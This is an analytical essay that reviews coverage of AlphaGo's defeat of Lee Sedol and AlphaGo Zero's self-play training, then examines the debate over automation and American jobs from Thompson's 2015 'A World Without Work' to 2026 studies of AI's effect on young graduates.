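Moyer's article came out on 29 March, two weeks after the match. RealKM's full reprint, *How Google’s AlphaGo Beat a Go World Champion*, tells the story in the present tense and mostly from Lee's side. Moyer contrasts AlphaGo, supported by more than 100 scientists, with Lee, who has his own brain and about 12 ounces of coffee. Lee's jaw drops at move 102 of game one, a sharp invasion of the kind he was known for, and afterwards he puts his chances at 50 percent. After the second loss, he and some colleagues stay up until 6 a.m. looking for a weakness in AlphaGo. After the third, he apologises to the public and says he felt "powerless".

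Moyer also shows how quickly the mood changed among Go players. Korean professionals had joked that Lee was about to earn the easiest million dollars in the game. By game three, the American commentator David Ormerod felt "physically unwell", and Lee's friend and rival Gu Li spoke of a lonely battle against an invisible opponent. Hundreds of people chanted Lee's name when he won game four. Lee then asked to play black in the last game because AlphaGo had seemed weaker when playing black, and he wanted to win without that advantage.

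The article has some factual slips. It opens on "March 19, 2016", four days after the match ended. A blog that quoted the opening that month gives the same date, so the mistake was probably in the original. Moyer (2016) presumably meant 9 March. He also dates DeepMind's *Nature* paper to February instead of 28 January. He calls Lee the strongest player in the world, although Ke Jie of China had led a widely used ranking since late 2014.

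Moyer's explanation of AlphaGo is thin. He writes that it plays itself millions of times and revises its algorithms according to which sequences win more often. This is a fair description of self-play, but he leaves out the program's two neural networks, its search and the human games it learned from. Omitting the human games is misleading, because he writes that people spent more than 2,500 years building up their knowledge of Go and that AlphaGo can do the same much faster. The program that beat Lee had started from what people already knew. Moyer also tells readers that AlphaGo is improving as they read, but Silver and colleagues describe training in separate runs of about three weeks, a day and a week, and no part of it let the program learn from an opponent during a game.

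Moyer draws no conclusion about AI risk or jobs. He writes that the match meant "not much, in and of itself", because AlphaGo would have overtaken Lee sooner or later. He thinks it matters more that a program able to master Go could master "anything easier than Go". That would presumably include a good deal of paid work, but he does not pursue the idea. He hints at unease only once, when he remarks that human hands build machines, "at least for now". He ends with a Reddit comment by Andy Salerno, a computer scientist, who wrote that "AlphaGo is us" and that Lee should feel no shame. Salerno's line was truer than a reader of the article could have known, because AlphaGo had learned from human games. It may not have consoled Lee, who retired in 2019 and said that AI had become an opponent nobody could defeat.

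While the match was still going on, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence for years, pointed out that AlphaGo's games looked evenly matched to human players, yet the program won in the end. He wondered if this was what superhuman play looks like (*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky, 2016). After game four, he added a note that the game had at least partly invalidated his argument.

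### Learning without human games

In October 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which studied no human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program started from completely random play and learned by playing against itself. It also had one network instead of two, used no rollouts, and took only the stones on the board as input, whereas earlier versions had also used some hand-designed features.

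The main change was to put the search inside the training. A network combined with a search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the search can act as its teacher. For each position, the network gives a probability for every move, p, and a prediction of the winner, v. The search then produces better move probabilities, π, and the finished game supplies the actual result, z, which is +1 or −1. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained the network to reduce

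(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is large when the network predicts the wrong winner, and the second is large when its move probabilities differ from the search's. The third keeps the weights, θ, small. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better move probabilities to train on, and the cycle repeats.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, was stronger than the version that beat Lee. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, running on a single machine with 4 of Google's specialised chips, while its opponent used 48. Only part of that margin came from dropping the human games. Silver and colleagues found that using a newer type of network and merging AlphaGo's two networks into one each added about 600 Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games. AlphaGo Master is a fairer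 comparison because it used the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept the hand-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 after 40 days of training, which suggests that human examples had held the program back much less than the 100–0 result implies.

AlphaGo Zero also needed an enormous amount of practice. In the three-day run, Silver and colleagues had it play 4.9 million games against itself. Someone who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

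### Chan and the "alien" games

Chan's article appeared that same week. Slashdot's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* linked to it on 20 October, and Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reprinted it in full under the same headline. She opens with an 1835 match in Japan. According to legend, ghosts showed one player three winning moves, and his young opponent coughed up blood and died some weeks later. She writes that computers were now revealing such moves.

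The players she quotes were amazed. Shi Yue, a leading Chinese professional, said the games were how he imagined Go in the far future. Will Lockhart, who co-directed a documentary about Go, compared them to "people sword-fighting on a tightrope". Michael Redmond, the highest-ranked Western player, had spent four months studying them for weekly videos and found "some inhuman element" in them. He explained that people learn Go through stories about why a move works, and some of AlphaGo's openings were so hard to explain this way that players gave up trying.

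These reactions do not support the headline. Chan states that the players were discussing 55 games that an older AlphaGo had played against itself. She identifies it as the version that had beaten the world's champions, including Ke Jie in May 2017, which was AlphaGo Master. The moves that seemed to come from another civilisation therefore came from a program that had begun by imitating people. Chan also writes that DeepMind had not yet disclosed AlphaGo Zero's own games, but a Slashdot reader pointed out on 20 October that it had. Another reader wondered whether experts would also call human games alien if told that a machine had played them, which nobody in the article had tested.

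Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, but later favored variations that had been unknown. It learned "ladders" only late in its training, though human beginners learn these long capturing sequences almost at once.

Professionals were already copying AlphaGo and had begun to invade corners early at the 3-3 point, three lines in from both edges. In The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017), the professional Xu Ying said a teacher would never have allowed the move so early. Chan reports that this had not yet brought them consistent wins, perhaps because they did not know how to follow it up. Redmond suspected that people might still respond better than AlphaGo in some corner sequences they had analysed for generations.

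### From Go to general AI

Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* called the win over Lee "a decisive step on the road to overtaking the natural variety" of intelligence. Hassabis was more careful, writing in a March 2016 post that "we're still a long way from" a machine that could flexibly learn the full range of human intellectual tasks. A blog reprinted the post as *What we learned in Seoul with AlphaGo* (2017).

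Hassabis was right about AlphaGo, and Moyer's phrase "anything easier than Go" shows why. Go has exact rules, both players can see the whole board, every game has a clear winner, and a computer can easily play millions of games. Many tasks that people find far easier have none of these advantages. One Slashdot reader asked how anyone would represent a pile of laundry to a computer as neatly as a Go board. AlphaGo Zero's three-day rise from random play was not an intelligence explosion either, because it improved its play using a learning method that people had designed.

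DeepMind extended AlphaGo Zero's methods to chess and the Japanese game shogi with AlphaZero, and then built MuZero, which did not need to be told the rules. Silver and Hassabis had named protein folding as a possible use in 2017, and DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, later won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. But AlphaFold learned mainly from structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories, not from self-play.

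Today's general-purpose language models resemble the AlphaGo that beat Lee more than they resemble AlphaGo Zero. Developers first train them to predict human-written text, then improve them through trial and error, often on problems whose answers a computer can check. A valid proof or a program that passes its tests gives almost as clear a signal as a won game, which helps explain why AI has advanced so fast in mathematics and programming. Chan's headline accurately described where Go programs were heading, but the rest of the field still had a great deal to learn from humans.

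Even in Go, superhuman strength did not make programs reliable. Researchers later found tactics that a good amateur could use to beat Go programs far stronger than any person. The problem was still open in 2024, when *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* examined it. The writer Gwern Branwen lists the paper in his *‘AlphaGo’ directory*.

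## "A World Without Work" and the fear of losing jobs to machines

Eight months before AlphaGo beat Lee, *The Atlantic* made the threat to ordinary jobs its cover story. In *A World Without Work*, Thompson (2015) asked what would happen to Americans if technology permanently removed much of their work.

Thompson opens in Youngstown, Ohio, a steel city that once had one of the highest median incomes in the country. On 19 September 1977 Youngstown Sheet and Tube announced that it would close its Campbell Works mill. Within five years the city lost 50,000 jobs and $1.3 billion in manufacturing wages. Depression, domestic violence and suicide became more common, and the caseload of the local mental-health centre tripled within a decade. John Russo, a professor of labour studies there, told him that the cultural breakdown mattered even more than the economic one.

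Youngstown is good evidence of what losing work does to a place, but poor evidence about the effects of automation because, as Thompson writes, the city's steel industry suffered when manufacturing moved abroad. The collapse was also sudden, whereas he expected technology to gradually push down wages and the share of adults in full-time work. He thought it very unlikely that unemployment would reach 30 or 50 percent within ten years.

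### Thompson's signs and remedies

People had predicted the end of work for centuries and been wrong. Thompson thought this time might be different partly because the share of economic output paid in wages had fallen to its lowest level since records began in the mid-twentieth century. Two Chicago economists, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, attributed almost half of the fall to businesses replacing workers with computers and software. Thompson also compared AT&T, which was worth $267 billion in 1964 (in 2015 dollars) and had 758,611 employees, with Google, which was worth $370 billion in 2015 and had about 55,000. The comparison proves little, because a company's market value depends on the profits investors expect, and two companies don't represent the whole economy.

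Thompson was also worried about men. About one in six American men aged 25 to 54 had no job, and the share who were neither working nor looking for work had doubled since the late 1970s. He admitted that economists were not certain why. Finally, software was spreading further into ordinary work. The four most common occupations were retail salesperson, cashier, food and drink server, and office clerk. Together they employed 15.4 million people, and researchers at Oxford rated all four as highly susceptible to automation.

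He called these signs "murky and suggestive". The cover line was bolder: "technology will soon erase millions of jobs". The blog post *World Without Work, Amen* (2015) called that line a provocative exaggeration of a much more thoughtful essay.

Most of the essay is about how people might live without regular jobs. Some would have more leisure. Thompson doubted they would use it well, because surveys showed that jobless men spent most of their free time watching television, using the internet and sleeping. Others might make things together, as members of a large shared workshop in Columbus, Ohio, already did. Many would earn a living from a mix of odd jobs, like some of the people he met in Youngstown.

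Derek Thompson expected government to play a much larger role. A universal basic income, a regular payment to every adult, would replace lost wages but not the purpose and company that people get from work. He therefore wanted the state to pay people to do something, perhaps through an online marketplace where towns, charities and individuals could post jobs such as tutoring, disaster clean-up or art commissions. He also liked German work-sharing, in which a firm with 50 workers can cut everyone's hours by a fifth instead of dismissing ten of them.

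### How Frey and Osborne got to 47 percent

The Oxford estimate, which LaFrance also cited in 2016, comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013). Carl Benedikt Frey studied technology and work, and Michael Osborne worked on machine learning. They thanked Bostrom, among others, for suggestions.

With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations, choosing the ones they felt surest about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They then took nine ratings of each occupation from O\*NET, a US government database of job requirements. The ratings covered abilities they considered hard for machines, which were dexterity and working in cramped spaces, originality and knowledge of fine arts, and social skills such as persuasion, negotiation and caring for others.

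Frey and Osborne used a statistical program to learn how the nine ratings related to the 70 labels, then to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations could be automated. They called an occupation "high risk" if its probability was above 0.7. Those occupations employed 47 percent of American workers, or about 65 million of the 138 million in the data. Another 19 percent of workers were in medium-risk occupations and 33 percent were in low-risk ones.

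To test the method, Frey and Osborne trained the program on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels for the rest. It scored almost 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But this shows only that their judgements followed a consistent pattern. If they were wrong about what machines could do, the program would have reproduced their mistakes.

The 47 percent is also not a forecast of unemployment. An occupation with a probability of 0.71 adds all of its workers to the total, even if some of their jobs are never automated. Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Employers might find people cheaper than machines, and the law or public opinion might limit automation. The calculation uses the mix of jobs in 2010, so it leaves out any new work. Frey and Osborne gave the period only as "some unspecified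 number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

Their predictions about the limits of automation have also held up badly. They expected automation to slow down after a first wave in transport, offices and factories, because creative and social work would be harder to automate, and they put most science and engineering jobs at low risk. AI has since made some of its fastest progress in mathematics and programming.

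### Konczal's reply

On 29 June 2015, Mike Konczal, who wrote about economics for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, responded to Thompson in *The Hard Work of Taking Apart Post-Work Fantasy*. He called Thompson's article probably the best of its kind and hoped it would be the last one.

Konczal imagined *The Atlantic* of the 1850s correctly predicting that farming would shrink from 70 percent of the workforce to 20 percent within a century, but wrongly concluding that work would end. He accused Thompson of treating globalization and technology as one thing. He also objected to using the weak wages of recent decades as evidence about technology's long-run course, because institutions had done as much as machines to hold wages down.

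His larger complaint was political. If robots are about to take all the jobs, nobody needs to organise workers or fight for full employment, and liberals can resign themselves to low pay. He replied with some arithmetic. Suppose that the hours Americans work peak immediately and then fall by 4 percent a year. After 34 years a quarter of the work would remain (0.96^34 ≈ 0.25), and by then people would have worked about 2 billion more years between them. Konczal wanted to know what those years would be like. His total was actually too low. With about 150 million Americans employed in 2015, it comes to

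150 million × (1 − 0.96^34) / 0.04 ≈ 2.8 billion,

or somewhat less if part-time jobs count as part of a year.

Konczal also thought that stories about the end of work skip the transition. Work can shrink because some people leave the workforce or because everyone works fewer hours, and these need different policies. He thought the stories also encourage workers to see themselves as small investors, since only capital earns anything in the imagined future. His main objection was that they discuss leisure when they should discuss ownership. If a few people owned the robots, he expected politics to become more favourable to fascism than to equality, and thought people without work might spend their days "as refugees trying not to starve".

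He was right about globalization, as Youngstown shows. He was less fair about the transition, because work-sharing is a policy for reducing everyone's hours, and the people Thompson describes scraping by on odd jobs are not living in a utopia. Ownership is the more serious gap. The people who own the machines would probably have to pay for a basic income on the scale Thompson discusses, and he does not explain why they would agree.

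The farming example shows that an economy can lose most of its old jobs and still employ nearly everyone, but not that this will always happen. Former farm workers moved into factories and offices because machines could not yet do most of the work there. If a machine could learn new jobs as cheaply and quickly as people can, the precedent would no longer apply. Thompson had no evidence that such a machine was near, so in 2015 Konczal had the stronger argument about the next decade. He had not settled what would happen after that.

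### Bank tellers, factory robots and Las Vegas

In January 2016 the magazine published an economist on Konczal's side of that question, James Bessen of Boston University. Bessen (2016) argued in *The Automation Paradox* that automating part of a job often creates more of those jobs. His example was software that searches company documents for evidence in lawsuits. In one study the software found 95 percent of the relevant documents, while people found 51 percent. Yet the United States had gained more than 50,000 paralegals and legal-support workers since 2000, because cheaper searches led lawyers to search more and judges to allow it.

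Bessen explained in an article for the IMF (2015) that cash machines reduced the number of tellers in an average urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. At 13 tellers per branch, banks would have needed 54 percent more branches to employ the same number of tellers. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them, and teller jobs did not fall. Bessen acknowledged in a piece for the World Economic Forum (2016) that the jobs would have been lost if lower costs had brought in little extra business.

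Bank tellers are a less comforting example now, because their numbers have fallen steeply since Bessen's data ended. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but many branches became unnecessary as customers moved to banking online and by phone.

Bessen also reported that occupations with above-average computer use had grown 0.9 percent a year faster since 1980. Over the 33 years he covered, that would make them about a third larger than otherwise. But computers may not have caused the growth, since employers may buy more of them for work that is already expanding. Some of the new jobs also replaced others, as when graphic designers took over from typographers. Bessen thought that the gains and losses roughly cancelled out across the economy, and that low-paid workers bore most of the losses. He allowed that AI might change this, but only "decades into the future".

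Gillian White's 2017 article, which Nextgov reprinted that year as *How Many Robots Does It Take to Replace a Human Job?*, covered a study that did find job losses. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* compared local labour markets across the United States from 1990 to 2007. Jobs and wages did worse in areas with more of the industries that were adopting robots, such as carmaking. These areas had not been on a different path before 1990. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5 percent. The published version, *Robots and Jobs* (2020), put the declines at 0.2 percentage points and 0.42 percent.

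The answer to White's headline follows from the 0.2 points. If six in ten adults work, there are about 1,670 adults for every thousand workers, and 0.2 percent of 1,670 is 3.3 jobs. Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace* gives the same national figure. NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017) gives a local figure of 5.6, which is higher because it leaves out benefits, such as cheaper goods, that robots bring to other areas.

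This is much better evidence than the Oxford estimate, because Acemoglu and Restrepo measured what happened to people's jobs. But robots lowered the employment rate by only a fraction of a percentage point, because the country added only about one robot per thousand workers over the period. The left-leaning Economic Policy Institute objected that press coverage overstated the study's findings, which did not prove that automation would cause future joblessness. White was more careful than that complaint implies. MIT News quotes her conclusion that "just because an industry can automate doesn't mean that it will".

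Alana Semuels was less careful a few weeks later in *The Parts of America Most Susceptible to Automation* (2017), which Nextgov reprinted in full. She reports that Johannes Moenius and colleagues at the University of Redlands used Frey and Osborne's ratings to map the risk by city. They put 65.2 percent of jobs at risk in Las Vegas, 63.9 percent in El Paso and 62.6 percent in Riverside. The shares were high because these cities had many office, food-service and sales jobs. Silicon Valley and Boston looked safer. Semuels warns that anger could grow if some regions "see two-thirds of their jobs disappear", which treats jobs that machines might be able to do as jobs that people will lose.

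Semuels does not explain why nearly every large metropolitan area would have more than 55 percent of its jobs at risk when the national figure was 47 percent. Since most Americans work in large metropolitan areas, Moenius probably calculated the share differently, perhaps by averaging the probabilities instead of counting jobs with a probability above 0.7. Semuels gives the deadline once as 2025 and elsewhere as two decades away. She also quotes the claim that computers can already automate "almost any task" but omits the words before it in Frey and Osborne's paper, which exclude everything that needs dexterity, creativity or social skill.

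### American employment after 2015

Work did not disappear in the decade after Thompson's article. Unemployment was a little over 5 percent when the article appeared, fell to 3.5 percent by the end of 2019, jumped to almost 15 percent in the first weeks of the pandemic, and was back near 3.5 percent by 2022. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with jobs rose to its highest level since 2001. Among the men Thompson worried about, the proportion without a job fell from about one in six to about one in seven. Labour's share of income made no comparable recovery. That share can evidently stay low while almost everyone who wants a job finds one, so it was a poor warning sign of joblessness.

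Hiring has since weakened. In the opinion article *AI could cause a Jobs Armageddon. We can't let it happen*, California state senator Jerry McNerney (2026) reports that job growth fell from 1.46 million in 2024 to 181,000 in 2025, and that 92,000 jobs were lost in February 2026. He blames AI in part, but notes that many economists also point to tariffs, immigration policy and interest rates.

Thompson returned to the subject in April 2025 with *Something Alarming Is Happening to the Job Market*. He reported that unemployment among recent college graduates had reached an unusually high 5.8 percent and suggested that AI might be one cause. That August, Erik Brynjolfsson and two other Stanford researchers published the "Canaries" paper, which used millions of monthly payroll records. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 percent since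 late 2022. In *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, Thompson treated the paper as stronger evidence for his suspicion but described the whole question as unsettled.

Most of the evidence since then has been against this view. In *The Atlantic* in April 2026, Rogé Karma's *The job market for young people is brutal. Is AI to blame?* argued that graduates seemed to be doing badly largely because of how unemployment is measured. The official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Adam Ozimek and Nathan Goldschlag found that many young people without degrees had stopped looking, which made their official rate misleadingly low. When those people were counted, young people without degrees had done worse than graduates since 2023. Goldschlag and Sarah Eckhardt also tried five ways of ranking occupations by exposure to AI, and none showed a meaningful effect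 on jobs. Karma blamed a general hiring freeze, which most hurts people looking for their first job.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu provide a newer test. They reasoned that by the summer of 2026 enough workplaces used AI for an effect to appear. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees, and found no significant rise in recent graduates' relative unemployment. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one as unemployed raised the graduates' unemployment rate by almost two percentage points, but again not significantly more than in earlier summers.

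These studies make a large effect unlikely, but they could miss a small one. Fairlie and Wu used the government's monthly survey of about 60,000 households, which includes few recent graduates, while the Stanford researchers had far more records. *Is AI putting graduates out of work already?* (2026), an analysis published in May, concluded that AI may be harming some graduates' prospects. Brynjolfsson still expects effects on entry-level jobs, but he said in August that there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction" (Slashdot, *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*, 2026). Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, also sees no significant effect on the American labour market, Lichtenberg reported in July in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026). Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, had warned in 2025 that AI could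 eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

### Tyrangiel's cover story

The magazine returned to the subject in March 2026 with a cover article by Josh Tyrangiel, *America Isn’t Ready For What AI Will Do To Jobs* (2026), which the Turkish site Kritik Bakis reposted in full. While Thompson had gone to Youngstown to see how people live after the jobs are gone, Tyrangiel mostly interviewed economists, executives and politicians, and asked whether anyone had a plan.

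He is more alarmed than Thompson was, mainly about the speed of change. David Autor, an economist at MIT, told him that an occupation can lose 3 percent of its workers a year for decades without much harm, but that faster losses cause trouble. Acemoglu expected companies to adopt AI slowly, as factories had adopted electricity, whose main economic gains took 40 years to appear. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia disagreed, because clever machines can help install themselves, and he expected "a very noticeable labor-market effect" as early as 2026. The studies published by the autumn had not found one, though Korinek could still prove right about the speed.

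Tyrangiel concedes that the data showed no clear damage. Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Federal Reserve, told him it was too early to tell. Much of the article's alarm therefore comes from executives, who had predicted huge cuts in early 2025 and then stopped talking about them. Tyrangiel finds their silence ominous, but it is weak evidence, since a company with no plans to cut jobs would also have little reason to discuss cuts. Even announced cuts are hard to interpret. In *How worried should Americans be as AI threatens jobs*, a PBS interview with Bennett and Jacobson, Tyrangiel said that investors expected results from AI spending and that companies might make cuts whether or not they attributed them to AI.

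His remedies are more modest than Thompson's. He mentions basic income and a shorter working week mainly to say that such ideas come and go with each scare. He gives more attention to reviving a federal programme that retrained workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, and to expanding the government's household survey so that economists could see AI's effects.

Tyrangiel also asks who would benefit from the new machines, a question Konczal had accused writers like Thompson of avoiding. Senator Bernie Sanders raised the same question with him and wanted a tax on large companies that use robots. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, went further and proposed that the government own part of the AI companies, with "50 percent as a starter".
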